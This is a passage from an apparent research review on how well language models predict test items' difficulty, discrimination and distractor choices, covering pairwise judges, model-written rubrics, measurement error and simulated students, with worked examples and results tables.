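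The useful variation therefore came from differences between models. GPT-5.5 answered 96% of the items correctly, and Qwen2.5 1.5B only 21%. An item gets a high discrimination estimate if strong models tend to get it right and weak models tend to get it wrong. Some of those items also separate strong readers from weak ones, but a model may fail for reasons unrelated to how people learn English.

The correlation also depends on which models are included, ranging from 0.169 to 0.253 when one family of models was left out at a time. Some of the models may have seen the items in training, since the collection was already public.

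### Using the estimate to find weak items

The estimate might help a test maker decide which items to review first. Of the 793 items, 103 had a discrimination of 0.2 or less. If reviewers had checked the 20% of items with the lowest estimates, about 159 items, they would have found 42 of these weak items. A random selection of the same size would have contained about 21.

But 117 of the items they checked would have been above the threshold, and they would have missed 61 weak ones. The estimated values also have a typical error of 0.270, twice that of assigning every item the overall average. Chen and colleagues conclude that the estimate can support human review but cannot replace pretesting.

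### Pairwise tests of discrimination

There is very little evidence from pairwise comparisons. GPT-4o did slightly better than guessing on 154 pairs of quiz and practice questions. Worden, Heffernan and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *FoundationalASSIST* and found accuracies below 50%.

Their data come from ASSISTments, an online platform for American school mathematics, and include 1.7 million answers from 5,000 students. Most of the problems are for grades 6 to 8. The team fitted the two-parameter model to problems with at least 50 answers each and formed 6,666 pairs that differed in discrimination. Four open-weight models had to choose the problem that better distinguishes students who understand from those who don't. They also had to choose the harder problem in 9,999 other pairs.

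| Judge | Harder problem | More discriminating problem | Gap in a of 0.1 to 0.5 | Gap in a of 0.5 to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 68.6% | 31.1% | 38.3% | 23.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.7% | 40.3% | 44.6% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 63.9% | 43.5% | 46.4% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B, reasoning version | 63.7% | 46.9% | 48.8% | 44.9% |

(The last two columns break down the accuracy for discrimination.)

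GPT-OSS scored so far below the 50% expected from guessing that it must have been responding to a feature of the problems that correlates with low discrimination. Its accuracy fell when the real gap in discrimination was larger. Reversing all its choices would have given the right answer on about two-thirds of the pairs.

Worden and colleagues suggest that the models treated harder problems as more discriminating, although harder problems are often less so. That fits what Chen and colleagues found on reading items, but it may not be the whole explanation. Suppose that GPT-OSS always chose the problem it rated harder, that those ratings were right 69% of the time, as in the difficulty task, and that its mistakes were unrelated to discrimination. Its accuracy at identifying the more discriminating problem would then fall to 31% only if the harder problem were less discriminating in practically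 every pair. Other features, such as length, may also have contributed to its errors.

Reversing a judge's choices would be a risky remedy. According to *Assessing student learning in quantum computing* (2026), which describes the development and repair of a test item, both very easy and very hard items tend to discriminate less. In a test with many very easy items, the harder item of a pair could well discriminate better, and a reversed judge would wrongly choose the easier one.

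ASSISTments also scored problems differently from an ordinary exam. If students asked for a hint or revealed the answer, the platform counted the problem as wrong even if they entered the right answer. A problem's discrimination therefore partly reflects who asked for help.

Neither pairwise test includes a commercial model newer than GPT-4o. GPT-5.5 was the best direct predictor in Chen and colleagues' study, but we don't know how well it would choose between two items.

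### Training on answers from students of different ability

The highest correlation comes from models trained on students' answers. Ormerod (2026), in *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, used 754,000 answers to 275 multiple-choice items from a state English test for sixth-graders. Ormerod divided the students into 20 ability groups, each with a label such as "Basic" or "Exemplary", then trained a Qwen3 model to take an item and a label and reproduce the share of the group that chose each of the four options.

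For a new item, the trained model gives the probability of a right answer at each of the 20 labels. These probabilities form a curve when plotted against ability, and the curve is steeper for items with higher discrimination. Fitting the two-parameter formula to the curve gives both a and b.

The largest version that Ormerod tried on these items, with 14 billion parameters, reached a correlation of 0.446 with real discrimination. Its correlation with difficulty was about 0.50, so discrimination was only slightly harder to predict. The smallest version, with 1.7 billion parameters, reached 0.238 for discrimination. ModernBERT, which Ormerod trained as a baseline, reached only 0.061, and it also failed on the Cambridge items.

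The training method probably explains much of the improvement. A model trained only on one discrimination value per item has 275 numbers to learn from. Ormerod's models were trained on how choices changed from one ability group to the next, which is the information that discrimination summarises. Chen and colleagues had asked models without such training to act as weak or strong students, and the models' answers hardly changed.

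With so few items, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.35 to 0.54. Ormerod also doesn't report whether items about the same passage always stayed together when the data were divided for training and testing. If they didn't, the model may have had an easier task than it would with a new passage. Chen and colleagues kept such items together. Ormerod considers the method useful for low-stakes screening but not yet a replacement for pretesting with people.

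Other trained predictors have had more trouble with discrimination. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Han and colleagues predicted both statistics from item texts and descriptive labels. Discrimination was harder to predict, and the predictions relied more on the labels.

### Popular distractors and the students who choose them

Distractors raise the same problem, because it matters which students choose them as well as how many. In the kettle item, "it depends on the pressure" easily passes the 5% threshold for an effective distractor. But it attracts the strongest students, so the item fails to separate them from weaker ones.

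Test developers can check for this by plotting how often students choose each option against their score on the rest of the test. *Assessing student learning in quantum computing* uses these curves to find out why an item is not working. The correlation between choosing a distractor and the total score summarises the same pattern in a single number. For a sound distractor, this correlation is negative because weaker students choose it more often.

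Models can partly predict how popular a distractor will be. In *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025), the probabilities models gave to wrong options correlated at 0.28 to 0.37 with how often students chose them. When models got an item wrong, even small ones picked the students' most common wrong answer more than half the time.

Chen and colleagues found a similar correlation of 0.315 on 502 of the Cambridge items, using the share of model answers that went to each distractor. The models and the candidates had the same most frequent wrong answer on 53.9% of items, compared with 34.9% for random choice.

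Worden and colleagues asked their four models directly which wrong answer students choose most often. A typical wrong answer is 2/5 for 1/2 + 1/3, which comes from adding the numerators and denominators separately. On 234 problems, the models' accuracy ranged from 35.5% to 47.9%, compared with 35.8% for guessing. The models did worse at naming the least popular wrong answer, with accuracy between 20.5% and 39.7%, again compared with 35.8% for guessing. They would be of little help to a teacher who wanted to replace a wrong answer that nobody chooses.

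Predicting which students will choose a distractor is even harder. Chen and colleagues measured how choosing each distractor correlated with total score, first among the models and then among real candidates. The two sets of values correlated at only 0.086 (confidence interval 0.032 to 0.136). The models' answers therefore gave some indication of which wrong options would be tempting, but almost none of whether those options would tempt weak or strong candidates. Someone writing the kettle item who was correctly warned that "it depends on the pressure" would be popular might even see that as a reason to keep it.

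## Why a question's text does not fix its statistics

A pairwise judge reads two items and predicts how a group of people will answer them. Its predictions can be wrong for several reasons. An item's statistics can differ between groups, and the facts that make an item hard may not appear in its text. The judge may also rely on the wrong features, or the students' results may be so imprecise that they rank the two items in the wrong order. These causes can occur together, but each should produce a different pattern of errors, so existing results give some idea of where each one matters.

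### Two items that trade places

Suppose that item A has a discrimination value a of 2 and a difficulty b of 0, while item B has an a of 0.5 and a b of −0.2. The two-parameter model gives these chances of a right answer:

| Student's ability | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 12% | 40% |
| 0 | 50% | 52% |
| +1 | 88% | 65% |

Item A is much harder for a class of students at −1, while item B is much harder for a class at +1. The gap exceeds 20 percentage points in both classes, so the pair would have qualified for Nguyen and colleagues' benchmark with either class, but the correct choice would have been different. A judge that sees only the two items and always gives the same answer must be wrong about one of the classes.

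The order changes where the two curves cross:

θ = (a₁b₁ − a₂b₂) / (a₁ − a₂)

The curves for items A and B cross at 0.1 / 1.5, or about 0.07, which is near the middle of the ability range. Many pairs cross too far from the middle for the crossing to matter. If one item has a = 1 and b = 0 and the other has a = 1.2 and b = −1, the curves cross at −6, where there are no students. If both items have the same a, as the Rasch model assumes, the curves never cross, and the same item is harder in every group.

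An item's discrimination also depends on the group taking it. The next table shows two classes. In each, half the students have one ability level and half have another. The correlations are between success on the item and ability itself, which the total score on a long test would approximate.

| Class | A: proportion correct | B: proportion correct | A: correlation with ability | B: correlation with ability |
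|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half at −1, half at +1 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Half at +2, half at +4 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

Item A separates students far better than item B in the first class. In the second class, almost everyone answers item A correctly, so item B separates students better even though its curve is flatter.

Groups can also differ in what they have learned. Suppose two equally able classes take the item about the energy needed to turn water into steam, and one teacher has written the figure on the board every lesson while the other has mentioned it once. The item's difficulty, b, might be −1 in the first class and 1 in the second, which gives an average student a 73% chance of success in the first and 27% in the second. Testing specialists call this differential item functioning. *Difficulty as a Proxy for Measuring Intrinsic Cognitive Load Item* (2025) describes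 item response models such as Rasch as less dependent on the sample, but these models cannot give an item one true difficulty if two groups learned different things.

On the EduAgent quizzes, viewers who saw marks on the slides did better than the rest, even though the questions were the same.

Not knowing which group answered the questions is still a poor explanation for most of GPT-4o's errors on difficulty. The three annotators who judged EduAgent pairs had no profiles of the viewers either, yet they chose the easier question clearly more often than GPT-4o did. Not knowing the group is a more plausible explanation for errors on discrimination, where the annotators did no better than guessing and said they would need to know the students.

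For the medical exams, Xiong and colleagues' prompts described the candidates only as students at American medical schools or graduating physician assistant students, with nothing about their ability or background. A model can probably describe both groups reasonably well in general terms, but it may be much less able to identify which facts their courses repeat and which they barely mention.

### What the text leaves out

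An item's difficulty depends partly on what students have learned in a course or from everyday life. For example, a question about the uses of computer vision is easier if most people already know them, but its text doesn't show whether they do.

On professional exams, the rules for writing items remove further clues, leaving little for a program to find. One example is the predictor that Ha and colleagues trained on USMLE items in 2019. As Xiong and colleagues recount, it used 113 linguistic features, numerical representations of word meaning, and a measure of how hard each item was for a program that searched the medical literature for the answer. No single feature had a correlation with difficulty much above 0.11, and all of them together reached 0.32.

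Ha and colleagues thought the writing rules were largely responsible. USMLE writers must leave out padding and complicated wording, and they must not give away the key by, for instance, making it longer or more specific than the other options or repeating a word from the stem. These rules make the exam fairer, but they also remove many of the differences in wording that a program could use to tell hard items from easy ones.

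In the 2024 competition on USMLE items, the winning team tried two specialised medical language models. Both did worse than similar general-purpose models and worse than always predicting the average difficulty.

But the text contained more information than these programs extracted. Claude Opus 5's single ratings had rank correlations with difficulty of 0.443 on the USMLE and 0.488 on the PANCE, whose difficulty values had never been public.

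These correlations set a minimum for how well an informed reader can predict an item's statistics from its text, and a better model may raise it. They don't measure how much of the remaining error comes from facts no reader could know.

In the quiz experiment, GPT-4o had a full lecture transcript for EduAgent but only short topic descriptions for the database course. With plain prompting, it was still less accurate on EduAgent than on the database questions, averaging 63.7% versus 67.3% for difficulty and 63.1% versus 64.0% for discrimination. This is rough evidence that missing course material is not the main obstacle to predicting these statistics.

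The questions and students were different, so this is weak evidence. A transcript also doesn't show what viewers already knew or which parts of the lecture they would forget by the time of the quiz.

In the database course, all the medium and hard questions also came with a hint that students could open before answering, according to Abdelrahman and colleagues. Students who opened a hint were wrong more often than those who didn't, presumably because they were already struggling. The hints may still have made some hard questions easier than they look. GPT-4o could not take this into account because the hints were not part of the learning material it received.

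### Rubrics written from real exam results

If judges simply look for the wrong things, better instructions should help. Xiong and colleagues tested this with rubrics (written scoring guides) that a model derived from real exam results.

Claude Opus 5 received all 466 USMLE training items and, separately, all 370 PANCE training items, each with its difficulty percentile and its place in one of five bands, from the easiest fifth to the hardest. For each band, Opus 5 had to describe what the items had in common, which items did not fit the description, and what separated the easier items from the harder ones. Its instructions were to rely on the data and not on what usually makes exam items hard.

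A second pair of rubrics was for comparing items. For each exam, the team chose 250 pairs of items that differed in difficulty by at least 1.5 standard deviations. Opus 5 first judged each pair in both orders without seeing the results. It then drafted a rubric from the pairs it had judged correctly both times and its reasoning about them, and revised the draft after seeing the pairs it had judged wrongly or inconsistently.

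Four themes ran through the rubrics:

- **Converging cues.** An item is easy if everything in it points to the same answer. In one PANCE item, a man snores and is sleepy during the day, and the question asks which finding would support sleep apnoea. The key is obesity, one of its best-known risk factors.
- **Misleading cues.** An item is hard if a prominent detail supports a wrong answer. One of the hardest USMLE items describes a hospital patient with a throbbing big toe, a fever and a joint fluid sample still to be analysed. The key is a result typical of gout, but the fever suggests an infected joint.
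- **Competing options.** Several answers may be defensible. A patient on the blood thinner warfarin has a dangerously high test result after accidentally taking a double dose. The key is to skip that evening's dose, but lowering the daily dose or referring the patient to a specialist also sounds sensible.
- **Facts that cannot be derived.** One PANCE item asks which of a woman's conditions rules out a copper contraceptive coil. The answer is Wilson disease, in which copper builds up in the body. Candidates who have never learned this restriction may choose one of the more familiar risks on the list, such as an earlier blood clot.

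None of the rubrics treated long stems, the number of options or the presence of pictures as major sources of difficulty.

Xiong and colleagues then tested the rubrics on items and pairs that were not used to write them. Twelve models rated 201 USMLE items and 158 PANCE items from 0 to 100, with and without a rubric. The models took the rubrics into account. Eleven of the twelve mentioned a difficulty band in at least 82% of their explanations, compared with almost none without a rubric.

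The clearest change with the rubric was in how the models used the rating scale. Without it, none of the three GPT-5.6 models rated any USMLE item above 68, although a fifth of the training items belonged between 80 and 100. With it, their highest ratings rose to between 86 and 91. Gemma 4 used only ten values without the rubric and 35 with it.

But the commercial models became worse at putting the items in order:

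| Judge | USMLE, no rubric | USMLE, rubric | PANCE, no rubric | PANCE, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.443 | 0.436 | 0.488 | 0.476 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.394 | 0.352 | 0.421 | 0.391 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.389 | 0.286 | 0.427 | 0.361 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.385 | 0.291 | 0.453 | 0.387 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.297 | 0.212 | 0.405 | 0.350 |

All ten rank correlations fell, although the change for Opus 5 was negligible. Of the seven open-weight models, however, four improved on the USMLE and two on the PANCE. Llama 3.3 70B gained the most on the USMLE, rising from 0.134 to 0.267, but fell from 0.317 to 0.272 on the PANCE.

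The rubrics seemed to help on another measure. Xiong and colleagues also checked how well the ratings matched the five difficulty bands, using weighted kappa, which penalises large misses more than small ones. With the rubrics, Opus 5's kappa rose from 0.196 to 0.326 on the USMLE and from 0.162 to 0.245 on the PANCE.

A small example shows how both results can be true. Suppose four items have real percentiles of 10, 30, 70 and 90, and a model rates them 5, 10, 25 and 30. The order is correct, but the hardest item is rated three bands too low. With a rubric, the model rates them 10, 35, 95 and 75. No item is more than one band off, but the two hardest have swapped places and the rank correlation drops from 1 to 0.8, so the first set of ratings is better for choosing the harder of two items.

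The comparisons showed no overall benefit either. Seven open-weight models judged 1,200 pairs from each exam in both orders. Accuracy rose in eight of the 14 combinations of model and exam and fell in six, and the average across all 14 fell by about half a percentage point. Gemma 4's accuracy rose one point on the USMLE and fell five on the PANCE.

With a rubric, reversing the order of the two items also changed the models' answers more often in 11 of the 14 combinations. Gemma 3 gave the same answer in both orders on 81.9% of the PANCE pairs without the rubric and 69.2% with it. Both rubrics included an instruction to apply the same standards to both items. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a model given several criteria may weight them differently depending on which item it reads first.

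### What the rubrics leave open

The experiment makes it less likely that giving strong models a list of what makes items hard would much improve their predictions of difficulty. Xiong and colleagues think the models may already apply many of the same criteria without being told. A written rubric may also capture only part of what a model uses when it judges an item directly, which would help explain why Opus 5 did not benefit from its own rubric.

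The models may still lack the right criteria. One model wrote each rubric in a single attempt, and no medical educators or professional item writers checked them. Each band had fewer than 100 items, so some of the patterns may be accidental. The rubrics for comparing items came from pairs with large gaps, so they may be of little use for closer pairs. The study also had no control rubric of similar length but with unhelpful content, so the length of the instructions alone may have disturbed the models' judgement.

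The commercial models only rated items one at a time, so we don't know whether a rubric would help them choose between two. The study also covered only difficulty. GPT-4o's criteria for the quiz questions did not cover whether strong and weak students would answer differently, so discrimination has more room for improvement.

The rubrics' content may be more informative than their effect on the scores. In the middle band of the USMLE, Opus 5 found that perhaps a fifth of the items tested a single fact and read like the easiest items in the exam. It attributed their greater difficulty to students rarely practising these facts. About a third of the items in the hardest band also looked easy, often because the typical clue that students wait for was missing.

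How often students practise a fact depends on what medical schools teach, and a model can only guess at this from an exam item. Opus 5 found these exceptions because it had the exam results. It also warned judges not to treat their own "instant recognition of the disease" as evidence that an item was easy. The warning is sensible, but a judge can't use it to work out which easy-looking items candidates will get wrong.

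The rubrics for comparing questions contradict each other on some points. Under the USMLE rubric, a question is easy if only one option involves the right organ system or type of drug, however obscure the fact it tests. Under the PANCE rubric, judges should ignore how implausible the wrong options are, because questions with implausible options were often the harder ones. Choosing a specific drug is hard under the USMLE rubric even when the diagnosis is obvious, but usually easy under the PANCE rubric if the drug is a standard first choice that students have practised.

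These differences might come from the candidates or from how the two organisations write items, or the patterns Opus 5 reported may not be real. If the differences are real, the same feature of a text can make an item easier in one exam and harder in another, and a judge would need results from the exam in question to know which applies.

### When the results themselves are imprecise

A judge's correct prediction can also be scored as wrong if only a few people answered the item, because its measured statistics may differ considerably from those a larger group would produce.

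Let T be an item's true value, meaning the value in a very large group of similar people, and let O = T + e be the measured value, where e is random error. The error has nothing to do with the judge's scores J, so J and O have the same covariance as J and T. But O varies more than T, which lowers the correlation:

r(J, O) = r(J, T) × √reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in O that comes from real differences between items. If it is 0.64, a perfect judge would get a correlation of only 0.8, the square root of 0.64. This reduction is called attenuation. Random variation in the judge's own scores also lowers the correlation, so the full formula uses the square root of the product of the two reliabilities.

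The amount of random error depends mainly on how many people answered. For a proportion correct p and an item-total correlation r, the standard errors with n people are approximately

SE(p) = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

SE(r) = (1 − r²) / √(n − 1)

A pairwise judge has to predict the gap between two items, and both measurements contribute to its error. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is √2 times that of one item. This table assumes p = 0.6 and r = 0.3:

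| People per item | Error in p | Error in a gap in p | Error in r | Error in a gap in r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 (EduAgent) | 0.062 | 0.088 | 0.117 | 0.165 |
| 100 | 0.049 | 0.069 | 0.091 | 0.129 |
| 789 (database course) | 0.017 | 0.025 | 0.032 | 0.046 |
| 1,000 | 0.015 | 0.022 | 0.029 | 0.041 |

The figures of 62, from the data of Xu and colleagues, and 789 are averages, so some questions had fewer answers.

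On EduAgent, a gap of 0.15 in discrimination, the minimum for a pair to enter the benchmark, is smaller than its own standard error.

Choosing the pairs with the largest measured gaps makes this worse, because it favours pairs in which random error widened the gap. About 20% of the possible EduAgent pairs differed by at least 0.15 in discrimination. Even if all the questions discriminated equally well, chance alone would produce gaps that large in about 36% of pairs if the true item-total correlation were 0.3, and in about 20% if it were 0.6.

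The true values probably lie in this range. In a quiz of 12 equally hard questions, even a question unrelated to all the others would correlate with the total at 0.29, because the total includes it. The calculation is rough, since the same people answered both questions and their errors are not quite independent. Still, the benchmark contains no more of these pairs than chance could have produced, so many of its "correct" answers for discrimination on EduAgent may be wrong.

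If a share w of these answers is wrong, a judge that picks the truly better item with accuracy A gets a measured accuracy of

A × (1 − w) + (1 − A) × w

With w = 0.4, even a perfect judge would score only 60%, so the annotators' 53% on discrimination and GPT-4o's 63% with plain prompting may be poor measures of their ability. The annotators found the task hard, and part of it may have been impossible.

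Random error matters much less for difficulty. About 40% of the possible EduAgent pairs differed by at least 0.15 in proportion correct. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation is about 0.18, twice the standard error of 0.088. Real differences then account for about three-quarters of the variation, and only about 2% of the pairs in the benchmark have the wrong answer marked as correct. A judge with a true accuracy of 65% would still score 64.4%, so wrong labels explain few of GPT-4o's errors on difficulty.

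The database course is a better test of discrimination, because a gap of 0.15 is more than three standard errors there. GPT-4o's plain accuracy was 64%, almost the same as on EduAgent, and random error can explain very little of the shortfall. Random error also can't explain results well below 50%, such as the 31% that GPT-OSS scored when it compared the discrimination of school maths problems, because the wrong labels it causes pull a judge's score towards 50% from either side.

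A question's statistics depend on the conditions in which students learn and answer, however many answers are collected. The database students worked at their own pace, and some used hints, so the statistics partly reflect how they practised. The EduAgent lectures lasted only five minutes. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) considered that too short to show how students learn over a whole lecture, and collected new data from hour-long classes for *Classroom Simulacra*. Having more students watch the five-minute videos would have made the statistics more precise, but they would still have described learning from a very short lesson.

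On large exams, random error in the difficulty estimates is usually too small to matter. *Representing Visual Evidence for Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) uses Rasch difficulties based on a median of 2,155 answers per item, with a median standard error of 0.054. The difficulties of the PANCE training items have a standard deviation of 1.04. If their standard errors were similar, their reliability would be above 0.99, and attenuation would barely lower a judge's correlation.

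If random error alone limited a perfect judge to the 0.488 that Opus 5 reached on the PANCE, the reliability of the difficulties would be 0.488², or 0.24, and their standard error would be about 0.91. For an item that half the candidates get right, the standard error of the difficulty is roughly 2/√n, where n is the number of people who answered it. A standard error of 0.91 would therefore mean that only about five people had answered each item, far fewer than any licensing exam would rely on.

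*Difficulty as a Proxy for Measuring Intrinsic Cognitive Load Item* left out every item with fewer than 100 answers, which removed 1,425 of its 3,040 stand-alone questions. It also counted only each learner's first attempt. The typical EduAgent question has about 62 answers, so it would not have met the 100-answer minimum.

How many answers a benchmark needs depends on the statistic. Under the same assumptions as in the table, a gap of 0.15 in proportion correct reaches twice its standard error with about 85 people per item. The same gap in discrimination takes about 300.

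## Simulated students as an alternative to a judge

The three annotators who compared quiz questions found it hard to say which one would better separate strong students from weak ones, because they did not know the students. A language model can simulate students, and a researcher can analyze their right and wrong answers like those of a real class. If eight of ten simulated students answer one question correctly and only five answer another correctly, the first should be easier. If those five also have the highest total scores, the second should be good at separating strong students from weak ones.

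### How QG-SMS works

The method that Nguyen and colleagues propose, called QG-SMS, gives GPT-4o the same lecture material and pair of questions as an ordinary pairwise judge. GPT-4o then works in three steps:

1. **Profiles.** It invents at least ten students, each with a name and a description of how well they understood the lecture. The prompt asks for the mix of understanding found in a real classroom.
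2. **Predictions.** It predicts whether each student would answer each question correctly, allowing for lucky guesses. If it expects a wrong answer, it also names the distractor that would confuse the student.
3. **Comparison.** It reads the questions again together with the predictions, and chooses the one that better meets the requirement.

Simulating students led to the right choice on the two computer vision questions. GPT-4o predicted that an attentive student called Alice and a beginner called Bob would be equally likely to get the application question right, but that students like Alice would do better on the recall question. It therefore chose the recall question as more discriminating, whereas the debate had led to the choice of the application question.

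The third step is still a pairwise judgement. Nguyen and colleagues do not calculate proportion correct or discrimination from the predictions, so their scores don't show how accurate the predictions were. They repeated the first two steps five times and got a similar spread of predicted results each time, but a simulated class can be consistent and still differ from the real one.

### More stable, but hardly more accurate

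This table compares QG-SMS with whichever of the six ordinary prompts did best on each measure, in per cent:

| Pairs | QG-SMS, AA | Best ordinary prompt, AA | QG-SMS, CA | Best ordinary prompt, CA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EduAgent, difficulty (124) | 68.55 | 68.95 | 65.32 | 54.84 |
| Database course, difficulty (162) | 69.44 | 70.99 | 64.20 | 59.88 |
| EduAgent, discrimination (61) | 66.39 | 65.57 | 55.74 | 50.82 |
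| Database course, discrimination (93) | 66.66 | 65.05 | 56.99 | 53.76 |
| EduAgent, distractors (75) | 79.33 | 73.33 | 74.67 | 64.00 |

For difficulty, QG-SMS had the highest consistent accuracy on both datasets, but its average accuracy was slightly lower than the debate prompt's. Its advantage is therefore mainly that it is more consistent. On EduAgent, it gave contradictory answers on about 6% of pairs, compared with 35% for the debate prompt.

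On the 124 EduAgent pairs, the debate gave a stable answer, meaning the same one in both orders, 81 times and was right on 64 of them. QG-SMS gave 116 stable answers and was right on 81. That is 35 more stable answers but only 17 more correct ones, about as many as tossing a coin for the extra 35 would produce. The stability of QG-SMS helps someone who can ask only once, because the order of the questions matters less. But someone who asks twice and ignores contradictory answers would have been right more often with the debate (79% of stable answers, compared with 70%).

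Knowing the students should help most with discrimination, but QG-SMS improved average accuracy there only slightly. Each pair gets two verdicts. QG-SMS got 81 of 122 verdicts right on EduAgent, one more than the best ordinary prompt, and 124 of 186 on the database course, three more than the best ordinary prompt.

The improvement on distractors is larger, with nine more correct verdicts out of 150. An older method called KDA, which uses answers from several language models in place of students' answers, came close with 77.33%. But Nguyen and colleagues used the EduAgent results to decide whether a high or a low KDA score should count as better, which gave KDA a small advantage.

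### Telling a model to be a weaker student

In QG-SMS, GPT-4o predicts what a simulated student would do on a question. Many other simulations instead ask the model to answer as the student, which requires a capable model to make the mistakes that student would make.

A short instruction is usually not enough to make a model answer like a weak student. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 21 models answer items from the USMLE, the Cambridge reading exams and the SAT, with and without a prompt to act as a weak student. Accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. GPT-5 went from 94.6% to 93.9% on the medical items, and from 97.6% to 97.8% on SAT reading and writing. The largest drop among the 84 combinations of model and test was 5.5 points, for the old Llama 2 13B. The weak and good students simulated by Chen and colleagues differed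 just as little on the Cambridge items.

Newer models are no better at imitating children. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" Is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on reading questions that 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 had answered. The prompt described a typical pupil of 10 or 11 who might not always be right. The pupils averaged 69%, while the models scored between 96% and 99%. Random guessing averaged 38%, but its spread of scores was closer to the pupils' than any model's was.

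That comparison also shows the limits of matching a spread of scores, because random guesses contain no information about which questions are harder, apart from how many options each has.

Weaker models score about as well as real students only some of the time. *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) placed 11 models on the same Rasch scale as American students. No combination of model and prompt matched the average student in both subjects and all three grades.

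*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) calls the problem competence leakage, meaning that a simulated learner shows knowledge its profile says it lacks. In *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* (2026), seven existing methods left scores on SAT algebra within 14 percentage points of the ceiling, whatever the student's profile. The paper's remedy is to draw each student's errors at random, based on a map of what that student has and hasn't mastered, instead of letting the model decide when the student errs. Accuracy then follows the profile. But someone has to supply the map, and a test maker with a new item may not know which gaps in knowledge would make students fail it.

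Balog and Bakken tried another remedy, which limits how much of a text the model can use. The model first writes down a few statements from the text, then answers from those notes alone. This brought the simulated results much closer to the pupils'.

### Using a model's own mistakes

A researcher can also drop the role-play and let the model answer normally, in the hope that the items that are hard for students will also be hard for the model. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) tested this with 18 open-weight models on 549 NAEP items in reading, American history and economics, and 504 Cambridge reading items. It treated the probabilities a model gave to the four options as a prediction of the distribution of students' answers.

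Large models put almost all the probability on one option, so the team spread it out with a setting called temperature (T):

new probability of option i = p_i^(1/T) / (sum of p_j^(1/T) over all options j)

Setting T = 3 would change a model's probabilities from 97% for the key and 1% for each distractor to about 60% and 13%. The team chose the T that best matched the students' answers for each model and group of items. A test maker with new items could not do this, so the results are a best case.

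Even so, most correlations with proportion correct were weak. The highest were on the easiest Cambridge level, B1, where they ranged from 0.32 to 0.56. On some fourth-grade history items, several models were more confident in the right answer when the item was harder for pupils. Model size made no clear difference to the correlations.

Predicting wrong answers was harder still. Only a few very large models did significantly better than a baseline that gave every distractor the same probability, and only on the B1 items. Raising the temperature can't fix this, because it flattens the probabilities without changing how the model ranks the distractors.

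Buhl (2025), in *The answer may vary*, gave 60 anaesthesiology items to five models, 100 times each, and compared their answers with those of doctors in specialist training. The doctors averaged 57%, and the models between 58% and 85%. Three models' results correlated weakly (0.28 to 0.29) with how difficult the items were for the doctors. The two highest-scoring models' results showed no correlation. None of the five models' results predicted item discrimination.

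With only sixty items, a correlation of 0.28 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.50, so the results give little evidence about differences between models. The failure on discrimination is easier to explain, because discrimination depends on differences in ability and 100 runs of one model all have the same ability. If the runs differ only by chance, success on one item doesn't predict success on the others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 also gave consistent answers across runs, so their 100 runs were little more informative than one.

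### An accurate average with inaccurate items

A simulation can reproduce a test's overall results and still be of little use for choosing items. Coniam, Milanovic and Lampropoulou (2026), in *Exploring LLM Simulations for Pre-Operational Prediction of Reading Test Item Difficulty*, used a 30-item English reading test from the exam provider LanguageCert, which 671 people had taken. They asked GPT-4 to fill in spreadsheets with the answers of 671 imaginary test-takers, with a set number at each level of English. In the most detailed version, they also gave it a syllabus for each level.

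The simulated test-takers averaged 55.4%, compared with 56.8% for the real ones. The averages for each level were also close. At B1, for instance, they were 38.6% and 39.1%.

The simulation was much less accurate on individual items. On item 6, 84% of the simulated test-takers answered correctly, compared with 38% of the real ones. On item 27, the figures were 34% and 79%. Across all 30 items, the typical error was 15 percentage points. Predicting the real average of 57% for every item would have given a smaller error of 13 points.

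The simulated and real results for the items correlate at about 0.45, but most of that could come from the order of the items. In GPT-4's simulated results, the items got harder towards the end, and the real items also tended to get harder, though much less regularly. Assuming only that each item is harder than the one before gives a correlation of 0.42. GPT-4 may have filled in the spreadsheets to fit a general idea of how a test should go, without working through the items as 671 different people.

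### Simulated classrooms in mathematics

Acquaye and colleagues got the best results from role-play by simulating school classes for 631 multiple-choice maths items from the NAEP. Their prompts gave each student a grade, one of four NAEP skill levels and a description of what students at that level can do. A full class had 300 students, including 75 at the lowest level and 45 at the highest. They used the proportion of the class that answered an item correctly as the prediction.

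The skill levels worked better here than the short prompts in Li and colleagues' study. Simulated students at higher levels answered more items correctly. The fuller descriptions may have helped, and so may the choice of models, several of which were far from perfect at the maths.

The next table shows how many items each of the ten models could solve without a role, and how well its simulated classes predicted real pupils' results. The correlations are averages over grades 4, 8 and 12.

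| Model | Items solved without a role | Correlation with pupils' results |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 56% | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72% | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 74% | 0.72 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78% | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 0.43 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83% | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92% | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 92% | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 93% | 0.58 |
| Qwen3 4B | 93% | 0.60 |

Acquaye and colleagues' table shows an advantage for the Gemma family more clearly than one for models with weaker maths, although they conclude that weaker models make better simulated students. The four models that simulated students best do solve fewer items than the Qwen models and the larger Llama. But within both the Gemma and Llama families, the model weakest at maths was the worst at simulating students.

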